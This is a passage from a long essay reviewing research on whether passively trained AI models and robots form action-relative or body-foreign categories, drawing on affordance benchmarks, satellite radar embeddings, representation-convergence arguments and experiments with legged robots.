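Experimenters can look for a hidden category by training a small classifier on a model's internal numbers. With the model in the table, this would reveal the second number almost at once. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on image models to mark the parts of objects that people act on. Models that represented three-dimensional shape better also marked these parts better, and adding information about depth or the direction of surfaces improved the results further. Models that learned from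 pictures therefore contain at least some of the information needed to recognise affordances, as Gibson's emphasis on surfaces and layout would suggest.

With enough labelled examples, a classifier may succeed by learning the category itself instead of finding it in the model. The gain that Bartnik and colleagues got from action labels is similarly ambiguous, because their networks may have learned something new about swimming and climbing or given more weight to differences they already represented.

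### Hands, tools and the layout of visual cortex

A second comparison concerns the brain's grouping of hands with tools, which people born without hands also show. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, scanned 18 people as they looked at faces, bodies, hands, tools, other graspable objects such as bottles, and objects too large to grasp. They matched the three kinds of object for overall shape, so that the brain could not group them simply by whether they were long and thin.

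On the outer side of the left visual cortex, the areas that responded to hands and to tools overlapped, and the overlap covered 45% of the smaller area. Of the three kinds of object, tools produced the strongest response there and things too large to grasp produced the weakest. On the underside, large objects produced the strongest response and tools the weakest, and body parts and objects occupied separate areas. The visual cortex therefore groups the same pictures in two ways, one of which depends on action.

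Cortinovis and colleagues then tested three networks. One learned from unlabelled images and arranged its units on a simulated sheet of cortex, one learned to name objects, and one learned to name actions. All three separated body parts from objects, as the underside of the visual cortex does, but none was organised by action. In the network with the simulated sheet, the units that responded to hands overlapped no more with the units for tools than with the units for other graspable things. Both overlap scores were 0.59, where 0.5 means no relationship. The only hint of grouping by action was a small effect of graspability in the first four layers of the other two networks. These early layers usually detect simple visual features.

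These results rule out action as a main organising principle in the three networks. Cortinovis and colleagues did not train a classifier to detect a weaker distinction, like the second number in the lake example, so the networks may still encode one.

Cortinovis and colleagues leave open whether the brain groups hands and tools because people see them together or because people use tools. The network that learned to name actions may be a poor test of whether seeing them together is enough, because a network can name actions correctly without representing hands and tools alike. A model trained to predict what a hand will do next might be a better test.

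### Rating words by the parts of the body

Experimenters can also compare language models with people by giving both the same questionnaires. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used people's ratings of about 4,442 words. Seven of the rating scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, torso or head.

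Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. For each scale, they measured how well a model's ratings agreed with those of individual people, and how well those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
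|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-bodily (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The models did worst on the motor scales, as one would expect if knowledge about action comes from acting. But all four models are old, and the best of them already did much better than the rest. On the scale for hands and arms, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings agreed with one another, probably because its ratings resemble an average of many people's, which smooths out personal quirks. Even so, producing such ratings requires fairly accurate information about which words people associate with their hands.

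The order of difficulty also depends on the method. When Xu and colleagues compared how all the words related to one another, the two OpenAI models matched people only slightly less closely on the sensory scales than on the non-bodily scales, but much less closely on the action scales. Google's models matched people about as closely on the sensory scales as on the action scales.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, and this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26%. Training on images therefore seems to help, although the newer models also differed from the older ones in ways their makers have not published. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why action was hardest. People may seldom describe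 their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first reason is right, more written descriptions of movement or more video should narrow the gap, even for a model that never acts.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, further on people's ratings of English words to try to narrow the gap between the model and people. The correlation between how the model and people arranged 1,572 words, according to the senses and actions involved, rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

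In another version, Wu and colleagues used Dutch words and only sensory ratings. The model's agreement with people about actions still rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model may already have had some information about actions and begun to use it. But sensory and action ratings tend to be correlated, since people usually handle the things they know by touch. A model could therefore have improved on hand actions by treating them much like touch.

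Training on questions and answers instead of ratings barely raised the agreement about actions, to 0.14. The format of a test can therefore greatly affect how much a model seems to know. However, the model matched people most closely on different words before and after training on ratings, which suggests that this training did more than teach it to use the rating scale.

### What comes to mind unprompted

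Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou updated these comparisons in *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026) with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and mere word association. When people re-sorted the answers from three models, the results hardly changed.

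Compared with people, the models gave more word associations and fewer feelings. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with other words and categories, the best model's correlation was 0.33, and the correlation between groups of people was 0.91. Larger models did not reliably match people more closely.

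Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. The human figures come from comparing one group of people with another, whereas each model's profile comes from asking a single model ten times, which is more like questioning one person repeatedly. The people in the first experiment also answered in German about German words. Neither point explains why the models agreed with one another much more than with people, since the quirks of individual models would have lowered their agreement with one another too.

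Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including touch, taste, self-motion and emotion. The best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models could therefore rate how strongly a word relates to the body when asked, even though their lists of associations had not followed the human pattern.

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for these categories inside Google's Gemma models using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a model's internal numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features that tracked categories such as the senses and movement. Strengthening one of these features made the model list more properties of that kind. This is good evidence that the category is present and can affect the model's answers, so the mismatch in free association probably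 arises because the models have the category but don't use it as people do.

The word associations are also a rival way of organising abstract words that models from different companies share. They are unlikely to be body-foreign (organised around what a non-human body can do), because they come from how people put words together and nothing suggests otherwise. The result also concerns abstract nouns, so a model could list unusual associations for "justice" and still accurately describe what a person can do with a ladder.

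### Human-like concepts from words alone

Other work suggests that models can learn human-like concepts by predicting text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the language model LLaMA3-70B for the word that matched a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". After 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time.

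They then measured how similar two concepts were by comparing the model's internal representations of their descriptions. These similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The similarities also correctly predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the older method and 33% for guessing. The better models among 66 others arranged concepts in much the same way.

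These results are compatible with the poor scores on motor ratings, because overall similarity depends on many things at once. People and models can agree that a hammer is more like a screwdriver than a cloud without agreeing about how much people use their torso with each. The results count against the idea that a model trained on text must organise the world very differently from people.

*Body size as a metric for the affordable world* measures something closer to affordances. People saw 24 objects, with average sizes ranging from 17 cm to about 53 m, and judged which of 14 actions each one allowed. Objects of neighbouring sizes mostly allowed similar actions, but the similarity dropped to around zero between objects averaging 77 cm and those averaging 146 cm. The smaller objects were mostly for grasping, holding and throwing, and the larger ones for sitting or standing on.

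The boundary lay near the size of a human body. It moved down to smaller objects when people imagined being the size of a cat, and seemed to move up when they imagined being the size of an elephant, though the upward shift was not statistically significant. GPT-4, which received only the names of the objects, showed a drop in the same place as people. The evidence was weaker for GPT-3.5, and the earlier, smaller models BERT and GPT-2 showed no clear drop. The journal's editors rated the evidence incomplete, and 24 objects are too few to locate the boundary precisely.

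Still, GPT-4's result is what one would expect if a model's categories come from the people who made its data. GPT-4 had no body whose size could set a boundary, yet it produced the boundary that suits the people who wrote its training text. The cat and elephant conditions would be a useful further test for models. A model that had only memorised which verbs go with which nouns would keep the human boundary, while one that represented the relation between body and object would move it.

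### Judging actions from pictures

Tests of whether models can judge affordances in pictures give widely varying scores. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025) tested 17 models on 2,000 questions, some about misleading objects or culture-dependent uses. The best model answered 18% of the questions exactly right, compared with 81% to 85% for people. *PAC Bench* (2025) reports that the best model named at least one correct affordance in 41% of cases, and that almost no model ever named all the correct ones.

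Strict scoring explains part of this. A model that recognised each of an object's five affordances 90% of the time, independently of the others, would name all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But strict scoring can't explain why models so often failed to name even one affordance.

Newer models do better. *Robobench* (2025), a test of how well models could serve as a robot's brain, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 85.7 for predicting affordances, not far below people. Most of the other 17 models were weak or uneven. The rise from 18 to 85.7 doesn't measure progress on a single scale, because the tests differ. But the higher score does make the low scores of early 2025 a poor basis for claims about what models trained on human data can't do.

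These scores don't show whose actions a model's answers describe. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) come closer to testing this by varying the body in the question. They described either a human-shaped robot or one of six simple wheeled robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, showed the models what the robot's camera would see, and asked which objects the robot could act on and how.

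Jones and colleagues used the F1 score, which falls both when a model names something wrong and when it misses something right:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

A model that finds four of ten pushable objects and names no wrong ones scores 8 ÷ 14, or about 0.57. For the human-shaped robot, Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 scored 0.51 and Gemini scored 0.36. Many of their misses arose because the answer key contained only pushing, picking and lifting, while the models often proposed other things a person might do, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy. These answers were reasonable, and Jones and colleagues suggest that people check each answer in future tests instead of comparing it with a fixed list.

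The models made fewer suggestions of this kind for a robot described as only able to push or scoop, so they could adjust somewhat to another body. They did worse with a robot that could lift an object only by getting underneath it. GPT-5 and Claude said it could lift things lying on the ground, which a person could do but this robot could not. They may have replaced the robot's category with the human one, or failed to work out where the objects were, as Jones and colleagues suggest. The models also did better with food and sports equipment than with building materials, probably because their training data show people handling food and balls more often.

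### Telling a foreign category from a failure

Different studies can support different explanations for a mismatch. Comparing free association with ratings can show that a category is present but unused, especially when strengthening a feature inside the model also changes its answers. Comparing test formats, as Wu and colleagues did, can show that a probe was poor. It is harder to show that a category is missing, because another method might always find it. The best evidence would be a series of well-designed classifiers that all failed on one category but succeeded on others of similar difficulty. None of these studies provides that evidence for an action category.

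Finding a rival category requires comparing the model with something other than people. Bartnik and Groen did this in a limited way by comparing networks with four other sets of labels, and found that the networks grouped places mainly by their overall character. But people also produced all of those labels, so a grouping that no person would make could have appeared only as a poor match to all five sets.

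The earlier comparison of five places suggests a way around this problem. In that comparison, the step belonged with the pond for a wheeled robot but not for a person. A model that grouped the step with the pond would correlate poorly with people's groupings, as would a model that grouped the places at random, but only the first would correlate with a grouping calculated for wheels. An experimenter could calculate groupings for many bodies, human and otherwise, and see which one best matches a model's internal representations. The experimenter would need to choose photographs for which these groupings differ from simpler ones based on appearance, because ledges and steps also look alike. Even a close match to the grouping for wheels would not make the category body-foreign, because wheelchair users share it.

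## Models trained on non-human sensor streams

Most of the cameras that recorded the datasets described so far moved roughly as people do, approaching things, turning away from them and going through doors. A satellite does none of this, so its recordings may contain patterns that no human movement would reveal. A model trained on them might learn those patterns, but that would not show that any of them are relative to action.

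### A radar that never arrives

The European Sentinel-1 satellites send radar pulses toward the ground and record the echoes. They stay at nearly the same height, so nothing below them looms, and there is no image growth from which to calculate time to contact. But they pass over the same places repeatedly, and the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 InSAR Product Guide* explains how analysts use these repeat passes to detect ground movement.

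Each echo has a strength, which depends on the roughness and electrical properties of the surface. It also has a phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle, which depends on the distance. If the ground moves away from the radar by ΔR between two passes, the wave travels that extra distance twice, there and back. With a wavelength of λ, the change of phase is

2ΔR/λ cycles

Sentinel-1's wavelength is 5.6 cm, so the phase goes through one full cycle for every 2.8 cm of movement. Ground that has moved 0.7 cm farther away shifts the phase by a quarter of a cycle, and ground that has moved 3.5 cm shifts it by one and a quarter cycles. These shifts look the same at a single point, so analysts distinguish them by following the phase from point to point across the map.

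Analysts can compare two images only if the satellite took them from almost the same place, on the same path and with the same direction and viewing angle. They can't compare the images if the satellite's two positions are more than about 5 km apart. Smaller separations still add a phase difference that depends on the height of the land, so analysts subtract it using an elevation map. The atmosphere can also delay the signal. Once analysts have corrected for these effects, ground that has stayed still shows no change of phase.

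The radar measures movement only along its line of sight, so the orbit determines which ground movements look the same. If the radar looks down at 40° from the vertical, ground that sinks by 1 cm moves about 0.77 cm away from it, and so does ground that slides 1.2 cm sideways, away from the satellite's track. The two movements produce the same phase change. When the satellite passes in the other direction, it views the ground from roughly the opposite side, so the slide brings the ground closer while the sinking still takes it farther away.

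Ecological psychologists could count the steady phase of still ground as an invariant, because it doesn't matter what returns the radar to the same viewpoint, and an aircraft flying the same line twice would also work. In the formula S = g(f(M), E), the satellite's position is the same on both passes and only the surroundings, E, have changed, so the commands, M, make no difference. The link between the satellite's movement and the phase would be a sensorimotor contingency for a perceiver that steered the satellite and had mastered the effects of steering it, but a model trained on the archive doesn't steer anything.

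The phase change therefore depends on how the platform moves but not on anyone's action. It groups places by how the ground moved rather than by what a body can do there. No human sense could detect the phase change, but that alone doesn't make it a body-foreign category. A surveyor with ordinary instruments can measure the same sinking.

### What reaches the models

A passively trained model can learn from these phase changes. In *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Volcanic Unrest Detection*, Bountos, Papoutsis and colleagues (2022) trained a network on unlabelled maps of the phase difference between Sentinel-1 passes. The network then detected the ground movement that preceded an eruption at Fagradalsfjall in Iceland. Software had compared the passes to make the maps, so the network didn't have to learn to compare them.

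Many larger models never receive the phase. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google model (Brown, Kazmierski et al., 2025), summarises each 10 m square of land in 64 numbers for each year. It reads radar images from Sentinel-1 and camera images from two other satellite families. Training adjusts the numbers until other networks can use them to reconstruct those images, along with climate records, laser measurements of tree height and other data. According to the European Space Agency, the format of the Sentinel-1 images does not keep the phase. AlphaEarth therefore can't learn the phase change from its radar images, however large it becomes.

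Models built for radar alone often have the same limitation. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes one trained on about 320,000 images that record only the strength of the echo. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) notes that public radar datasets often consist of fully processed image files, and suggests that future work use the original data. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data that include phase, but its training task was to separate the different ways a surface scatters radar waves, not to compare passes.

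Engineers also remove most signs of the satellite's movement. Brown and colleagues aligned all the images to a common map grid. When a network reconstructs a satellite image from AlphaEarth's 64 numbers, it also receives the sensor's geometry, including the satellite's heading for Sentinel-1, so the 64 numbers don't need to contain this information and can mostly describe the ground. The training data thus include some record of how the sensor moved, but no record of it acting on the ground, because satellites only observe.

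### Traces of the orbit

Researchers have mostly probed AlphaEarth for properties of the land. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) used simple statistical models to predict such properties from the 64 numbers. For places not used in the fitting, the predictions accounted for over 90% of the variation in average moisture, but only 23% of the variation in when vegetation was greenest. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) reports that 2 to 12 of the numbers are enough to identify a type of land cover almost as accurately as all 64. These probes test only for categories people already have, so they could not have found an unfamiliar one.

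Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, used a more open-ended method from neuroscience. At 100 places in the United Kingdom, they averaged maps of the area around each point, giving more weight to points where a given AlphaEarth number was high. This showed what kind of surroundings went with high values of each number. Number 47 was high at the northern edges of woods and low at the southern edges.

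They do not explain this difference. Shade is a likely cause, because the midday sun in Britain is in the south and trees shade the ground beyond a wood's northern edge. The radar points roughly east or west, so its viewpoint would be more likely to separate eastern edges from western ones. Woods in New Zealand would test this, since their shadows fall on the southern side and the number should reverse if it tracks shade. People easily tell the shady side of a wood from the sunny side, so this grouping would not be foreign to them.

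Van der Plas and colleagues also found that elevation and nine types of land cover explained, on average, 46% of the variation in the numbers. The rest could include body-foreign categories, but it could equally consist of crop types, soil and noise.

A clearer sign of the satellites' movement comes from TESSERA, a University of Cambridge model that summarises a year of readings from Sentinel-1 and the camera satellite Sentinel-2. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a map of London made with the first version and found stripes along the satellites' tracks and abrupt seams, many of which followed the boundaries of satellite passes, not boundaries on the ground. At one seam, the number of usable radar observations also changed sharply. The model had partly grouped places by how often a satellite had observed them.

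Its training should have discouraged this by rewarding the model for giving similar summaries to different samples of readings from the same place. The second version uses all usable observations of each place and learns from a much larger network, and the stripes have disappeared from the same areas.

The stripes that divide London come from how the sensors moved, and no traveller would divide the city this way. But the division isn't action-relative, because 50 extra satellite observations don't change what anyone can do in a street. Ball and colleagues reasonably treat the stripes as a defect in a map, but the uncorrected version is more informative for studying how a platform's movement affects a model.

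### Wristbands and cars

Wearable sensors and cars record more action than satellites do. The predictions below about models trained on wearable and car data are inferred from the theories, not from measurements of such models.

A motion sensor in a wristband measures the arm's acceleration. People have no sense quite like it, but a person's movements determine what it records. A model trained on its readings should therefore form categories such as walking and climbing stairs. The readings don't include the wearer's motor commands, so they would be the same if someone else moved the arm in the same way.

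Unlike a satellite, a car approaches the objects it senses. Its lidar measures distance directly, and its radar can also measure how fast an object is approaching, so together they give the time to contact. A model can learn where cars go from these recordings, and it can also learn the effects of steering and braking if the recordings include those actions.

Cars don't climb stairs, so a model trained on driving recordings might learn to separate stairs from roads. But cars also seldom drive across lawns, though many could. A recording of ordinary driving therefore mixes the physical limits of cars with the norms drivers are supposed to follow. People who drive are familiar with both distinctions, so neither is likely to produce a body-foreign category.

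### The case for convergence

The sensor's movement would matter less if all capable models ended up with the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that they are converging on one, because as image models and language models improve, they increasingly represent the same pairs of things as similar. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

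Its mathematical argument concerns models that learn which observations occur close together in time. Up to a constant, the similarity such a model assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two close together. If every event produces its own distinct reading in each sensor, these probabilities are the same whichever sensor made the recording. A camera and a radar would then lead to the same similarities.

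Real sensors don't all capture the same information. Radar can detect that a field has sunk by 0.7 cm, but an ordinary camera can't. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that two models can develop similar representations only to the extent that their inputs share information. It also notes that robotics has not shown the same convergence as images and text.

The argument also assumes that every sensor records the same sequence of events, which fails when platforms take different routes. Suppose a walker and a drone each spend a third of their time in a courtyard, a third in a kitchen and a third on a roof. The walker mostly goes between the courtyard and the kitchen, so those two views occur together twice as often as by chance, giving a similarity of log 2, about 0.69. The courtyard and the roof occur together half as often as by chance, giving log 0.5, about −0.69. The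 drone mostly flies between the courtyard and the roof, which swaps the two figures.

Even with identical cameras, the two models would differ on which place is more similar to the courtyard. Each model's groupings would reflect how its body moves around, though the model would have learned them only from the order of the frames. The mathematics behind the convergence argument also shows how a passive model could acquire a grouping that depends on a platform's abilities.

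The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first seemed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated networks can score as similar because they have many units, or because researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of items between two networks to measure how much similarity arose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared.

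The networks still agreed about which items were nearest neighbours, but not about the distances between items. If two unrelated networks each list an item's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,001 items, the lists will overlap by about 1% by chance, so this measure needs little correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reliably reach.

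*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take a molecule as a string of letters and others take the positions of its atoms, but they represented small molecules in similar ways. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model.

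The models sometimes agreed without being right. Given structures very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. Training data also affected the representations more than network design did. The main limitation for the question of action is that a molecule in a given arrangement has the same energy no matter who handles it, so these results support convergence only on properties that do not depend on action.

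In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue instead that systems develop similar representations when they have similar data, goals, sensors and effectors. *Umwelt* is a biologists' term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Most models in studies of convergence learned from pictures people took or text people wrote, so their similarity may simply reflect this common origin.

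Bosch and colleagues support their view with systematic differences between species, between people, and between people and networks. They accept that some representations may be very widely shared, such as that of a solid obstacle, which echoes, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal. Their hypothesis is hard to refute in general because one can usually find some shared constraint to explain a similarity. It becomes testable once researchers specify which constraints matter before comparing the models.

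### What convergence would cover

John Wentworth's idea of *natural abstractions* is that many kinds of mind would form roughly the same concepts in the same environment. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that one agent's concepts determine another's under certain conditions. The two agents must make the same predictions about some set of observations, and each must have a concept that accounts for everything those observations have in common. Both agents' concepts then determine anything that can be worked out from each observation separately.

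A *natural latent* is a quantity that can be worked out from each observation and that accounts for everything the observations have in common. The temperature of a gas is an example. It can be worked out from any large enough portion of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no further information about another.

The theorem helps separate two kinds of action-relative category. If two photographs of a step have only the step's height in common, and each reveals that height, then the height is a natural latent. Either photograph is also enough to determine whether the step is under 7 cm, and so low enough for a certain robot's wheels. By the theorem, any agent whose concept accounts for what the photographs share has enough information to answer that question.

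But "under 7 cm" is not itself a natural latent, because it leaves out the exact height, which the photographs also share. An agent could know the height of every step without grouping the steps by whether the robot can descend them. Convergence could give very different systems the information they need to work out many affordances without giving them the same categories.

The four doors are a harder case because the locked and unlocked wooden doors look the same in photographs, and only a push tells them apart. An agent that pushes doors has observations that a watching agent lacks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the watcher's concepts will be enough to tell which door is locked. A shared record of somebody pushing the doors could supply the missing observations. Convergence arguments are thus strongest for properties that don't depend on action, weaker for affordances that depend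 on visible geometry, and weakest for categories that only an action reveals.

### Three platforms in one town

There is little direct evidence that passively trained models form body-foreign categories. None of the studies of satellite models described here reports such a category, and the stripes in TESSERA are not action-relative. Bosch and colleagues suggest comparing models with more varied training data, designs and bodies. An experimenter could isolate the effect of movement by keeping the scenes and the network the same and changing only the recording platform.

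In a simulated town, a walker, a wheeled robot and a drone could carry identical cameras and record the same number of frames. Each would choose at random among the movements it could make, so that the recordings reflected its abilities rather than its habits. The experimenter would train several copies of the same network on each set of recordings, because copies differ somewhat by chance, and then test them all on the same still pictures.

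The pictures would need careful selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that correlations alone can't settle what a model's internal state represents when several things could produce it. To test whether a model's category is barriers to wheels or steps, the pictures would need to include steps, ponds, which block wheels but aren't steps, and low kerbs, which are steps that wheels can cross.

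The platforms would also record different things, since only the drone would film the roofs from above. A second round could use only viewpoints that all three can reach. Every network would get the same frames, but each in the order that a different platform visited them. Any consistent difference between the networks would then come from the order of the views. In a third round, the experimenter could add a log of each platform's commands.

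If the convergence argument is right, differences between the networks should shrink as the networks and datasets grow. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the networks should still group by the platform that recorded their data. Ecological psychologists would expect differences wherever the recordings reveal different invariants. If the sensorimotor theory is right, the third round should also change the categories, though a full test would require networks that control the platforms themselves.

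The experimenter could look for a body-foreign category in the air near walls and ceilings, where the drone's rebounding airflow would shake its camera image. A network trained on the drone's video might learn to distinguish these places from open air. If it also did so in still images, at matched distances from the nearest surface, and the other networks did not, it would have learned a body-foreign category without ever flying.

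## Systems that act through non-human effectors

A drone's controller issues the commands that change the camera's view, unlike a network trained on the drone's video. According to the sensorimotor theory, this should affect how the controller categorizes the world. Small robots are good for testing this because a researcher can list everything they can sense and do.

### Sorting objects by what happens to them

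In *Active categorical perception of object shapes in a simulated anthropomorphic robotic arm* (2010), Tuci, Massera and Nolfi used artificial evolution to train a simulated arm with coarse touch sensors to tell spheres from ellipsoids. Nolfi and Davide Marocco had earlier evolved agents that sorted objects by moving. Artificial evolution tests many controllers, keeps the best and varies them at random to make the next generation. The best arms discriminated between the shapes almost perfectly and coped with new circumstances. They did this by moving to produce the sensations they needed and combining those sensations over time.

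One patch of an ellipsoid can feel much like part of a sphere, so a single touch would have been of little use. But the experimenters chose the two categories in advance, so the result is evidence about how a moving body can tell things apart, and it leaves open which things the body would group together if nobody scored its answers. The same is true of *A discrete computational model of sensorimotor contingencies for object perception*, an early attempt by Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel to turn O'Regan and Noë's theory into a program for robots. In simulation, an agent running the program came to follow objects, and a real robot used it to perceive them.

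Other robots form their own categories. The robot hand in *Affordance learning from range data for multi-step planning* (Ugur, Sahin and Oztop, 2009) had two programmed behaviours, a push and a grasp-and-lift. For each attempt, the robot stored the object's initial appearance, the behaviour used, and the effect, meaning the difference between its views before and after. The robot arm in *Bottom-Up Learning of Object Categories, Action Effects and Logical Rules* (Ugur and Piater, 2015) explored single objects in this way, formed categories of effects and of objects, and learned to predict an object's category from its appearance. It then tried actions on pairs of objects and learned rules that a planning program could use.

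Suppose such a robot pushes a ball, a box and a tin lying on its side. The tin rolls away like the ball if the robot pushes it across its length, but slides a little and stops like the box if the robot pushes one end. A robot that groups objects by effect could therefore put the same tin in two categories, depending on which way it lies. People use one word for the tin in both positions, so this grouping is unusual. It is not body-foreign, though, because anyone who has put a tin down on a slope knows the difference.

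Grouping objects by effect can also help a robot plan. In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) had a robot handle an unfamiliar object a few times and compare the results with the predictions for each of its existing categories. The robot then assigned the object to the category that fitted best, regardless of appearance. In tasks such as moving and stacking things on a table, the robot planned more precisely than with a method that categorised new objects by appearance.

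Engineers programmed these robots to form categories. *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* (2022) describes categories that arose inside a network as a by-product of prediction. One network turned a view of the agent's immediate surroundings into a short code. A second network used this code, the agent's action and its last movement to predict its next change of position, and the prediction errors trained both networks. The codes came to distinguish places where the same action has different effects, such as beside an obstacle or on another kind of terrain. After training in a few fixed environments, the agent steered about as well in new ones.

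Training did not reward the first network for recording what a place looked like, so two patches of ground in different colours could share a code if they affected movement in the same way. The study calls these codes affordances, using the term more broadly than Gibson did to cover anything nearby that alters an action's effects. On this definition, a person can perform the action of sitting down anywhere, and a chair counts as an affordance because it changes the result.

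### Ground that depends on the gait

Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, describe experiments with Puppy, a four-legged robot. Puppy has a motor in each hip, and its springy knees bend passively. Sensors measure the angle of each hip and knee and the pressure under each foot, so the robot has four motor commands and twelve sensor readings.

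To find out how the commands shape the readings, Hoffmann and his collaborators used *transfer entropy*. Write a for the current value of one signal, b for the current value of another and b′ for the second signal's next value. The transfer entropy from the first signal to the second is the average of

log₂ [p(b′ | b, a) ÷ p(b′ | b)]

Transfer entropy measures how much one signal helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second signal's current value reveals. If a motor receives one of two equally likely commands, a, and the command alone determines the next hip angle, b′, then p(b′ | b, a) is 1 and p(b′ | b) is ½, where b is the current angle, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. It is 0 for a joint that the motor doesn't affect.

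With random commands, the strongest links ran from each motor to its own hip, and weaker ones ran to the knee and foot of the same leg. The links changed when Puppy used a regular gait. In a gait that turned it left, the right hind leg dominated. In a bounding gait that drifted to the right, the motor signals predicted readings from the hind knees and the left foot. This was true on slippery plastic foil, but on Styrofoam and rubber, which grip better, the left foot met the ground at a different angle and the link to its pressure sensor disappeared.

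In this gait, Styrofoam and rubber belong together for the robot Puppy because the left foot's sensor goes quiet on both. A person sorting the three materials by hand might put Styrofoam with foil, as packaging, but would recognise the grouping with rubber once it was explained, because people also sort floors by grip. Hoffmann and Pfeifer measured the links between signals and did not test whether any program in the robot used this grouping.

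The gait affected the links more than the ground did, which makes the ground hard to identify from sensor readings alone. Take some invented figures. When Puppy bounds, its knee bends by 20° on foil and 30° on rubber, and when it turns, by 10° on foil and 20° on rubber. A bend of 20° then means foil in one gait and rubber in the other. If the four combinations are equally common, half of all readings are ambiguous, and a program that doesn't know the gait can do no better than

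½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

A program that knows the gait is always right.

The real robot showed the same pattern. Hoffmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Using Sensorimotor Contingencies for Terrain Discrimination and Adaptive Walking Behavior*, found that Puppy's terrain recognition improved when the program took the gait into account, and improved again when it used data from a longer stretch of walking. The robot could then adapt its walking to stay more stable.

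This fits the sensorimotor theory's claim that the relation between movement and input carries information that the input lacks. It does not support the further claim that a perceiver must control the movement, because a label for the gait was enough. Control can still help, because some gaits made the grounds easier to distinguish than others, and a robot that chooses its own gait can pick one of these. *Crawl N' Sense* is a gait designed to measure the ground with every step, and *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025) compares it with a more ordinary trotting gait on sand and on an artificial crust.

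A model can also learn from recordings of a robot it doesn't control. In *Terrain Classification for a Quadruped Robot*, Degrave, Van Cauwenbergh and colleagues in Ghent used recordings from Puppy II, a robot in Zurich. Their programs could classify the ground with or without labels, and most of the useful information came from touch and joint angles together. The programs learned as passively as any video model, but their data were much closer to a record of actions than video is. Puppy's motors drive the hips directly, so the motor commands can almost be inferred from the hip angles.

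Newer robots still classify the ground within a particular gait. *Nonvisual Classification of Ground-Condition by Artificial Proprioception* (2026) describes one that uses a normal walk on flat ground and an amoeba-inspired walk on rough ground, with a separate classifier for each. The classifier for the amoeba-inspired walk was right 54% of the time after a single step when it used acceleration alone, and 82% when it also used eight pressure sensors.

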